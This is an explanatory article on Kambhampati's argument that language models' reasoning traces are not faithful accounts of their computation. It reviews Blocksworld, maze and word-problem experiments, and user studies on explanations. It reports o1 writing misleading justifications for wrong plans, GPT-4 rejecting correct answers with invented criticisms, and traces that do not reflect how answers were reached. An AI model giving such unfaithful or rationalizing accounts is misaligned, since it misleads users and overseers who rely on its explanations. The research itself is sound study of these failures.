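# Subbarao Kambhampati's critique of reasoning traces and explanations from language models

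## What does Kambhampati claim, and what led to it?

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. His field is automated planning, the part of AI research on finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal.

Since 2025 Kambhampati and his colleagues have argued that people misread the text that many language models write before they answer. This text can run to pages and include phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute", and researchers and companies commonly call it the model's reasoning or thinking. Kambhampati prefers "intermediate tokens", a token being the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. A whole sequence of these tokens is a trace. He thinks nobody should take a trace as an account of how the model reached its answer,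 but he accepts that models which write long traces solve problems that earlier models could not.

### Training a reasoning model

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A reasoning model then learns, through further training, to write a long trace before answering. The usual example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because DeepSeek published an account of the method and lets users see the full traces.

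*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a math problem. It writes several completions, each with a trace and a separately marked final answer. The program, called a verifier, scores each final answer as right or wrong. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make completions with right answers more likely and the others less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

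The verifier checks only the final answer, not the trace. Suppose the model writes two completions for the same problem, one with a sound derivation and one with two arithmetic errors that cancel out. Both reach the right number and earn the same reward. The algorithm also spreads the reward evenly over all the tokens in a completion, so it reinforces the errors as strongly as the sound steps.

DeepSeek did try to make R1's traces easier to read. R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so the company added data and filtering for R1. But a readable step can still be wrong. Some developers have trained models with verifiers that score each step, though Kambhampati and colleagues think this approach has become less popular since R1's success.

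### The position paper

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) published the final form of their argument in the position paper track of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that treating intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking is wishful, has little concrete evidence behind it, creates false confidence, and may be steering researchers into fruitless work.

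The charge of wishfulness concerns the surface resemblance between traces and human thought. DeepSeek emphasized an "aha moment" in R1's training, when the word appeared in a trace as if the model had suddenly realized something. A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has already happened, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model's next step of computation differs from the previous one only because the context now holds one more token. That description of the mechanism is correct, and it makes the word alone poor evidence of a shift in the computation, though a shift could still have occurred just before the word appeared.

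To argue that evidence is lacking, the paper relies mostly on experiments in which models learned from wrong or irrelevant traces and still answered well, including the group's own work on mazes. The paper also warns of false confidence, because people use these systems to get answers they don't already have and often can't check. A fluent derivation encourages them to accept the answer, which can mislead them if wrong answers also come with fluent derivations.

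The paper cites efforts to make traces more readable as fruitless research, along with the habit of treating a trace's length as a measure of how hard the model worked. It also criticizes the developers of Searchformer, a model trained on step-by-step records of A\*, a standard search algorithm. They called it "more optimal" than A\* because it wrote shorter traces. Kambhampati argues that a shorter text in the style of an A\* record is not a more efficient run of A\*.

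The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the conclusion of the conference version, Kambhampati and colleagues say that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, but deny claiming that they never can. A trace that makes sense to a reader may do so because similar rationales were in the training data, and its match with the model's computation may be a coincidence.

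The paper also excludes tool calls, which are the commands and search queries that a model working as an agent sends to other software between stretches of intermediate text. The receiving program must be able to interpret them, and some have effects that can't be undone. The paper also doesn't object to research into how intermediate tokens help a model. It accepts that they do and offers its own explanations, chiefly that the tokens act as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person could understand them.

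These limits are easier to find in the 2026 version than in the May 2025 one. Both make the same four charges, but the later version adds the explicit "need not", the discussion of agents, and a warning against relying on intermediate tokens for safety monitoring. Its title now begins with *Position*, and its abstract spells out the belief under attack, that traces give the end user an interpretable window into the model's thinking.

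On the group's web page for the paper, Kambhampati and colleagues put the argument more bluntly, which makes it seem to claim more than it does. They state that intermediate tokens "have no formal semantic grounding", and they treat OpenAI's decision to hide the tokens of its o1 model as an implicit admission that such tokens are not interpretable. In the paper, they note that companies cite proprietary reasons for hiding them, which is a good enough explanation on its own.

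### Correct, faithful, readable

Kambhampati and colleagues avoid calling reasoning traces "post-hoc rationalizations", though people sometimes summarize his view that way. A model writes the trace before the answer and has it in context when it answers, so the trace can hardly be a justification after the fact. The phrase better fits the cleaned-up summaries that OpenAI showed in place of o1's hidden tokens, and the explanations a model gives when a user asks it to justify an answer. The researchers set both aside as a separate subject. They add that people's after-the-fact accounts often aim to teach or convince a listener and may reveal little about the thinking that preceded them, citing the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

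Three properties of a reasoning trace are easy to confuse. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" and then answer "408".

- Trace validity means that every step is correct under the rules of the procedure. This trace is valid. With "17 × 4 = 78" in the middle it would be invalid, even if the answer were still 408.
- Faithfulness means that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. If the model would have produced 408 from memory whatever the trace contained, the trace is valid and unfaithful.
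- Interpretability to the user means that a person can follow the trace and draw sound conclusions from it. The same sums scattered over ten pages of false starts in two languages might be valid and faithful, and still of no use to a reader.

Evidence about one of these properties does not settle the others. For example, if a checker finds errors in a trace, the trace is invalid, but the model's computation may not have contained the same errors.

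### The planning research behind the view

Kambhampati worked on automated planning before he studied reasoning traces. In that field, a program can check a proposed plan by following it action by action to see whether each action is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal. His group's favorite test is Blocksworld, a toy problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. A hand can hold one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. "Mystery Blocksworld" keeps these rules but replaces the names with unrelated words. "Block b is on block c" becomes "object b craves object c", and an empty hand becomes "harmony".

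Suppose b sits on c and the goal is to have c on b. The plan takes four actions in either version:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack b from c | Feast b from c |
| Put down b | Succumb b |
| Pick up c | Attack c |
| Stack c on b | Overcome c from b |

A classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible actions, handles the two versions identically because it ignores what the names mean. Language models did much worse on the renamed version. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave the leading models of the time 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best of the ordinary models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them in the plain version, but no ordinary model reached 5% in the renamed one. Even when the researchers added a full glossary to the prompt, translating every strange word back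 into blocks terms, GPT-4 solved only 10%.

Kambhampati calls what such models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they produce text resembling what they have seen, without using a procedure that would carry over to new cases. The group cites his 2024 essay in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*, "Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?", for this idea.

An obvious reply was that the models needed to be shown how to solve the problems. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts worked examples with written-out steps before the question, and many researchers believed that this taught the model a method. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this belief in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, a NeurIPS conference paper, using a very easy kind of Blocksworld problem in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is to build one specified stack. The examples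 showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems went up to twenty.

GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems with no examples, and only 6.9% with a general demonstration of what makes a plan correct. It solved 51.3% when shown a method that works for all Blocksworld problems (take everything apart, then build), and 59.3% when shown one written for this narrow class of problems. Accuracy fell steeply once the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns and had not learned the procedure.

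The scores support that conclusion less clearly. The general Blocksworld method gave GPT-4 most of the benefit of the narrow prompt, and with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus it did better than the narrow prompt, 37.1% against 24.5%. The drop in accuracy as stacks get taller is more persuasive, since stacking twenty blocks takes the same procedure as stacking three. A side experiment on arithmetic supports this result. Five models got every possible one-digit operation right but, even with worked examples, could not reliably solve long chains of those operations, so accumulating slips could not explain the failures.

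The same paper contains an early hint of the later work on traces. On a task of joining the last letters of words, GPT-4-Turbo scored 10% with no help and 51.1% with correct worked examples. Examples with incorrect steps produced nearly all of the same gain, raising the score to 48.2%.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (2024), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested whether a model could catch its own mistakes. They had GPT-4 propose a solution, criticize it and try again, for up to fifteen rounds. Besides Blocksworld, they used graph coloring (where no two connected points may share a color) and the Game of 24 (where the player combines four numbers to make 24). For comparison, they replaced GPT-4's criticism with a sound verifier, which accepts only correct solutions. They also tried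 asking the same question up to 25 times until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage solved out of 100 problems each.

| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier reports first error | Up to 25 tries, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

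Self-checking made results worse in three of the four cases, largely because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. In a separate test of its judgment, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. Its written criticisms cited nonexistent connections between points. In the Game of 24, its verdict sometimes contradicted its written working, as when it calculated that an expression equals 24 and then marked the expression wrong. Blocksworld was the exception, since self-checking helped there. Detailed feedback also helped in Blocksworld. GPT-4 reached 60% when the verifier only answered "wrong" and 87% when it named the first error.

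Results like these led Kambhampati and his colleagues to the design they describe in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). The language model proposes solutions, a separate verifier checks them, and the system outputs only those that pass. The position paper applies the same idea to R1, describing its training as "train time LLM-Modulo" because the verifier is used during training rather than when the model is in use. On this account, the verifier's signal explains the improvement, and the training can work even if the trace is not a sound argument.

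### OpenAI's o1 and its justifications

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first reasoning model the group tested. Valmeekam and colleagues called its results a "quantum improvement". The preview version solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. When random strings of characters replaced the names, it solved 37.3%. On 110 larger problems, with up to twenty blocks and plans of at least twenty steps, it solved 23.6%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard problems in about a quarter of a second each.

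The researchers also gave o1 a hundred problems with contradictory goals, such as having c on d and d on c at once. It correctly declared 27% of them impossible, but for 54% it produced a full plan, which was necessarily wrong.

o1 also justified some of its wrong answers. In one case, it counted an impossible goal as achieved because one of the goal's conditions had been true earlier, though it was no longer true at the end. In another, it counted a as being on c because a was on b and b was on c, although the formal problem statement did not allow that reading. The researchers wrote that o1 seemed to have gone "from *hallucinating* to *gaslighting*". These are anecdotes, and the paper gives no count of them. They are explanations written for the reader, not traces, since OpenAI hid o1's intermediate tokens, and "rationalization" is a fair word for them.

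Valmeekam et al. (2025) published a longer version of the study in a journal as *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*. They added tests of DeepSeek R1 and reported that placing o1 in a larger system improved its results further. They also found that other ways of spending the same money on computation could match o1's results.

### Which planning claims still hold

All of these scores are now out of date. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with Fast Downward and found that even the best did not plan robustly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with much harder problems. Its 2026 revision reports on 360 newly generated tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477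 blocks. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks. The strongest classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with half an hour per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. When the researchers replaced all names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. GPT-5 dropped to 152, and DeepSeek R1 dropped from 157 to 93. GPT-3.5 had solved none in either version.

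So it is no longer true that language models can't plan, or that their planning collapses when the names change or the plans get long, though names still make some difference. Kambhampati's points about computing resources and guarantees still hold, because the classical planners ran on a single processor core and a language model's plan still needs checking. Corrêa and colleagues did not repeat the tests on impossible problems or self-checking, so the older results on those may not apply to newer models.

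The planning studies tested whether models' answers were right, while the position paper's claim about traces concerns what a reader can learn from the text before the answer. A model could solve all 360 tasks while writing traces full of invalid steps, because training like R1's never penalizes those steps.

In the newer planning study, Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate tokens to find out whether it had recognized familiar problems behind the random names. The model named Blocksworld and three other domains in its traces, but never the remaining four. The researchers took this as a sign that its success on those four did not come from recalling the domain. That inference assumes that a model that recognizes a problem will mention it in its trace, and Kambhampati says nobody has justified this sort of assumption. The scores don't depend on that assumption, because the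 checking program determined them without using the traces.

Still, the critique lost some support as newer models got better at planning. Earlier models failed as soon as the names in a task changed, so it was natural to suspect that their written steps were imitation too. That suspicion is weaker for a model that solves 231 tasks written in random strings. The argument about traces now has to rest on experiments that check the trace and the answer separately, which the group set out to do with mazes.

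## Can a model reach the right answer through a wrong trace?

The main experiments appear in *Beyond Semantics*, which Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) circulated as a preprint and Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026) published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Kambhampati co-wrote both versions. The researchers trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each model learned to write out a search before giving its path, in a format rigid enough for a program to check every line, which nobody can do with the long English traces that R1 produces.

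### How the maze traces work

Each maze is a 30 by 30 grid of free cells and walls. The model receives the layout, a start and a goal, and must output a series of moves that reaches the goal without entering a wall. The training traces come from A\*, an algorithm that keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives every cell a score, f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps remaining. Here h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* always explores the open cell with the lowest f next.

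Suppose the start is (1,3), the goal is (2,5), and the only other free cells nearby are (0,3), (1,4) and (1,5). A "create" line puts a cell on the open list, and a "close" line marks it as explored. The two numbers after the coordinates are g and h. For the start, h is 1 + 2 = 3.

| Trace line | f | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| create 1 3 c0 c3 | 3 | The start goes on the open list |
| close 1 3 c0 c3 | 3 | A\* explores the start |
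| create 0 3 c1 c4 | 5 | A neighbor farther from the goal |
| create 1 4 c1 c2 | 3 | A neighbor closer to the goal |
| close 1 4 c1 c2 | 3 | A\* picks the lower f |
| create 1 5 c2 c1 | 3 | The next free neighbor |
| close 1 5 c2 c1 | 3 | A\* explores it |
| create 2 5 c3 c0 | 3 | A\* finds the goal |
| close 2 5 c3 c0 | 3 | The search ends |

The path is (1,3), (1,4), (1,5), (2,5). A\* never explores (0,3), because its f is too high.

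The verifier replays a trace line by line. It flags any line it can't parse, and any line that enters a wall, creates a cell not adjacent to the one just closed, or closes a cell that is already closed or was never on the open list. In the example, "create 2 5 c3 c0" would be an error right after closing (1,4) because the cells touch only at a corner. The verifier also rejects a trace that never closes the goal or whose path differs from the model's final answer. The published list of errors doesn't include exploring cells in the wrong order, so a trace can apparently pass without following the lowest-f rule.

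### Right answers with invalid traces

Each model had about 380 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 mazes. One was trained on mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which contain no loops. Another was trained on Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls. The researchers tested both on five types of maze, including Drunkard's Walk mazes, cave-like spaces carved out by a random walk.

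The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of mazes of its own type, and 81.1% of its correct answers came with a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that if trace validity reliably predicted correct answers, the share of correct answers with valid traces would consistently reach 100%.

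In the paper's figures, pooled across all five maze types, the Wilson model's answer was right about 98% of the time when its trace was valid and about 3% of the time when the trace was invalid. The gap is partly due to two maze types on which the model failed completely, but excluding them raises the 3% to 10% at most. The verifier's rule that the answer must match the trace also widens the gap. Even so, the paper's phrase "a pronounced lack of correlation" does not fit these numbers.

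The criterion is also strict, since a single bad line makes a whole trace invalid. A model that makes one error in 10,000 lines will write a flawless 1,000-line trace only about 90% of the time. The researchers chose this standard because earlier studies had judged traces only partially and informally. But a model with many invalid traces may still get nearly every line right.

A separate experiment suggests that the errors are more than random slips. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of correct answers had valid traces. On mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, that share fell to 51.8%, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%. These longer traces were roughly twice the typical length, so a constant error rate would have left a little under 80% of them valid. The model evidently made more errors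 per line on traces longer than those in its training data, which supports the researchers' view that it learned the style of A\* better than the procedure.

*Beyond Semantics* also checked the original Searchformer models and found that they too produced many correct paths after invalid traces. By contrast, *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025), a study of shortest paths through graphs, reports that its models mostly wrote perfect traces when their answers were correct.

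Kambhampati's group has since repeated the test on arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a set of artificial grade-school word problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. They trained the model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid traces, but at 23 operations 31.6% did.

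Of the 750 correct answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 234 had a step that used the wrong quantity but still gave the right value, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Such coincidences are common in iGSM, where all numbers wrap around after 22. In both groups, the answer still follows from the numbers in the trace, though the derivation is wrong. Most of the other invalid traces didn't parse.

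### Traces from the wrong maze

The most striking result in *Beyond Semantics* comes from a model trained on shuffled traces. Each maze in the training data came with its own correct path but with the record of a search through some other maze. The model learned to write a plausible search of the wrong maze and then a path through the right one, and none of its traces were valid. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved.

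| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, answers only | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, swapped traces produced the whole gain over answers alone. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, the Searchformer-style model did far better with swapped traces than with correct ones. A second pair of training runs gave the same ordering, with 87.8% for swapped traces and 66.3% for correct ones. The paper gives no answers-only result for Searchformer-style training, so it is unclear how much either kind of trace helped that model.

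A trace can therefore help without being about the problem. For the swapped models, the trace also can't be an account of how they found the path, because it describes a different maze. It is harder to draw conclusions about models trained on correct traces, because two models can reach similar scores in different ways, and a model trained on useful traces may well learn to use them.

The researchers' own experiment with mixed data hints that models trained on correct traces do use their content. They trained models on 50,000 Wilson mazes with varying proportions of swapped traces. Accuracy was high when all traces were correct, fell to 64.7% with a quarter swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped, and recovered when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But if models trained on correct traces ignored the content, swapping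 a quarter of the traces should have done little harm. The drop makes sense if the models had been relying on the traces and could no longer distinguish the correct ones from the swapped ones. The maze study doesn't test this directly by altering a trace partway through and checking whether the answer changes.

The study found that in 8.2% of the Wilson model's responses, the search followed the rules but the final path was not the one the search had found. The researchers call this a lack of faithfulness, though an error in copying the path would look the same.

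To see whether the findings extend to pretrained models, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces in plain English. They describe the results as largely consistent with the main study, noting that swapped traces greatly improved on the model's 1.3% accuracy before fine-tuning. But swapped traces were no better than training on answers alone, which reached 99.7% on Wilson mazes, compared with 98.0% for swapped traces. On one unfamiliar maze type, correct traces raised accuracy from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces gave 76.6%. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, but either way, this run doesn't reproduce the main finding.

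Puduppully and colleagues found that on word problems of up to 15 operations, a model trained on swapped traces scored 81.7%, while a model that wrote no trace scored 87.6%. At 20 operations, both scored close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero, while a model trained on correct traces scored 83.3%. The researchers suggest that the results differ from those on mazes because an unfamiliar maze has a different layout but fits in the same grid, whereas a harder word problem requires a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the last. The content of the trace may matter most when the model cannot do all the work in a single step of computation.

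A trace can contain useful information without being valid. When the researchers scrambled the words in the first 10% of each training trace's sentences, the model scored 83.9% at 20 operations, as well as with clean traces, though none of the traces it produced passed the check. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, it scored 43.5%, well above the 18.0% of the model with no trace. Scrambling keeps the names and numbers in the trace and leaves the later sentences intact, so these traces kept much of the information that swapping removes.

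### Rewarding only the answer

The researchers then trained their maze models further with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. They rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces.

On mazes of its own type, the Searchformer-style model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct answers with invalid traces rose from about 11% to 50% of all problems, which more than accounts for the improvement. The Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes also rose, from 79.9% to 89.6%, but its traces stayed about 98% valid. A model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy without producing any valid traces.

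So rewarding answers doesn't always degrade traces, but it doesn't prevent them from degrading either. This is the maze result most relevant to commercial models, because it comes from the same kind of training. It is less clear how bad the new traces were. The error that grew most was closing a cell that was not on the open list, which rose from 18% to 40% of the Searchformer-style model's responses. A model could make this error by moving to an irrelevant cell, or by leaving out a "create" line in an otherwise sensible search. The published counts don't distinguish between the two.

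### Does a longer trace mean more thinking?

The mazes can also be used to test whether models write longer traces for harder problems, because the number of operations A\* needs is an exact measure of difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) compared that number with the length of the Wilson model's traces.

*Beyond Semantics* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between trace length and difficulty on Wilson mazes, which means that sorting the mazes by trace length puts them in almost exactly their order of difficulty. On Searchformer-style mazes the correlation was 0.02. The researchers also gave the model 100 empty grids, with no walls between start and goal. It solved five, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data,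 and that the apparent link with difficulty comes from approximate recall.

The empty grids are a good reason not to treat a trace's length as a measure of effort. But the model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes, so its traces on them are weak evidence of how length varies with difficulty in a model that can solve both easy and hard problems of an unfamiliar kind.

Traces also get longer during reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek presented as a sign that R1 was learning to think. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, offer a duller explanation based on how GRPO shares out rewards. The algorithm collects a group of responses to the same question and scores each one by how far its reward r lies from the group's average:

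A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

It then divides A by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose two of four responses are right and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. A is then +1 for the right responses and −1 for the wrong ones. A wrong response of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 per token, but one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.001. The formula therefore penalizes wrong responses less per token when they are long, and it favors short responses among the right ones.

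Samineni and colleagues looked for this effect in a small Qwen model learning Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, the model's wrong responses first got shorter and then much longer. This growth did not appear when they trained the model only on its correct responses, which is decent evidence that average length can rise without any improvement in reasoning. However, correct responses also grew slightly under GRPO, although the formula alone should have shortened them, so something else must contribute. The paper cites an earlier variant of GRPO that removes the division by length, so the bias comes from a particular formula and not from reinforcement learning in general.

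### Wrong traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar experiment on reading comprehension, which is closer than mazes to what people usually ask a language model. They fine-tuned small pretrained models on traces with two checkable steps, first classifying the question and then picking out the relevant fact.

In one example, a list of facts includes a man's jobs at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The question is who else employed him while he was at the university. A correct trace labels the relation between the two jobs as "during" and quotes the fact about the museum. An incorrect trace gives another label and quotes a fact about an irrelevant job. Both end with the right answer, the museum. The table shows the percentage of final answers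 each model got right after training.

| Dataset and model | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

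*Position* reports that incorrect traces outperformed correct ones, but they did so in only three of the seven comparisons. The more basic problem is that answers alone beat correct traces in five of the seven. If correct traces don't help, we can't learn much from the experiment about why traces help.

The incorrect traces may also have been less wrong than intended. After training on them, the smaller Llama model still picked the right fact for 73.6% of CoTemp questions, compared with 79.4% after training on correct traces. On MARCO, both models picked the right fact more often after training on incorrect traces. Either the scoring was lenient or the training traces contained some of the right facts.

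The study shows that a right answer often follows a wrong trace in these models, and vice versa. Bhambri and colleagues also ran a statistical test on the two smaller models after training them on incorrect traces, and found no significant link between correct traces and correct answers. They took this as proof that the two are independent. But failing to find a link doesn't prove independence, and a weak link is to be expected in models that had learned to pair wrong traces with right answers.

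Two studies from outside the group support the same conclusion as the maze results, though both have limits. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found that a model trained on long traces performed nearly as well when the traces came from incorrect solutions or lacked typical reasoning words. But the structure of the traces was critical, so the steps may have to fit together even if some are wrong. *Position* also cites Dualformer, a successor to Searchformer that became more accurate after learning from A\* traces with steps removed. *Position* argues that removing steps destroyed the traces' meaning, but that goes too far, because a shortened search record still contains true information about the right maze, unlike a swapped one.

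## Do traces and explanations help people judge an answer?

Kambhampati had a standard for good explanations long before reasoning models existed. For several years his group worked on "human-aware" AI, systems that account for what the people around them know and expect. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes a rescue robot searching a damaged building while a human commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The robot finds debris on the shortest path and takes another route. The detour looks pointless to the commander until the robot reports the debris.

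### Explaining a robot's detour

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this idea into a formal definition. The robot has a model of its task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their costs. The user has a different model of the same task. The robot's plan is the cheapest one in its own model but not in the user's. An explanation is a set of changes to the user's model, and it is complete if the plan becomes the cheapest one there too:

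C(π, M) = C\*(M)

Here π is the robot's plan, M is the user's model after the changes, C(π, M) is the cost of the plan in that model, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in it. The changes must also agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't justify a detour by inventing an obstacle. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule the method would let a robot deceive people.

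Suppose three corridors, 10, 15 and 25 meters long, lead to the goal. Rubble blocks the 10-meter and 15-meter corridors, as well as a stairwell on another floor, but the user's map shows none of it. The robot takes the 25-meter corridor. If it reports only the rubble in the 10-meter corridor, the user will expect it to take the 15-meter one and still find the plan puzzling. Once it reports both blockages, the 25-meter corridor is also the shortest open route on the user's map, and the explanation is complete. The stairwell has no effect on the route, so the robot leaves it out.

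People can check this kind of explanation. A camera can confirm the rubble, and anyone with the updated map can recompute the shortest route. The blocked corridors are also the real reason for the detour, because the planner used the map to choose the route and would choose differently if someone cleared the rubble. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, call this property soundness. Their example is a loan refusal explained by the applicant's lack of collateral. If that is the real reason, the decision should change when the applicant provides collateral.

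A language model usually has no separate map or task model that anyone could compare with the user's. A reader can check individual statements in its trace or explanation, and sometimes a whole derivation, but usually can't tell whether the answer depended on them. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn against training a system to produce whatever explanations satisfy its users, since a misleading explanation may satisfy them. They say GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could generate plausible explanations of this kind.

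Faithfulness alone doesn't meet this standard. A full log of an A\* search faithfully records how the planner found its route, but the commander couldn't do much with it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation given only in the system's own terms a "soliloquy".

The definition also assumes that the robot knows the user's model and that the user can find the best plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tried the method on 27 people in a user study whose main title is also *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Each person saw 12 maps with a robot's route and decided whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct decision, lost 20 for a wrong one, and gave up 5 to see an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation decided correctly. But every route in the test was workable, and there was no comparison group without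 access to explanations, so we can't tell from the study whether explanations help people catch a bad plan.

### Which traces people find readable

Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate traces for the same five questions from CoTemp, the dataset about overlapping jobs and dates. Each of four groups of 25 saw one kind of trace. One group saw R1's own traces, another saw summaries of them, and a third saw post-hoc explanations of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote both the summaries and the explanations. The last group saw correct two-step traces, generated by a simple rule, from the researchers' earlier fine-tuning experiments. The table shows some of the ratings on a five-point scale.

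| | R1 traces | Summaries | Post-hoc explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model concluded what it did | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces did worst on every measure. In an earlier paper on the same ratings, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared R1's traces with the rule-built ones and reported p-values below 0.001 for every measure except frustration, where p was 0.013. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may simply be because the rule-built traces are a couple of sentences long and R1's are rambling.

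The participants rated how the traces felt to read but didn't have to decide whether the answer was right, so the study covers only half of what interpretability to the user requires. Its "faithfulness" score measures whether the steps seem complete and fit the facts in the passage, not whether they match the model's computation.

The researchers also fine-tuned four models on each kind of trace. R1's traces produced the most accurate version of every model except Qwen3 8B. The rule-built traces, which readers liked best, produced the least accurate versions. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the training traces that make models most accurate and create explanations for users separately.

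That advice is sensible, but it doesn't mean that unreadable text helps models. R1's traces are much longer than the rule-built ones, and some of that text may be useful intermediate work. The comparison also covers only four kinds of trace on one dataset.

### The false-trust study

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones to math, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering students. They recruited high school graduates online, who would understand the subjects but be unable to solve most of the problems.

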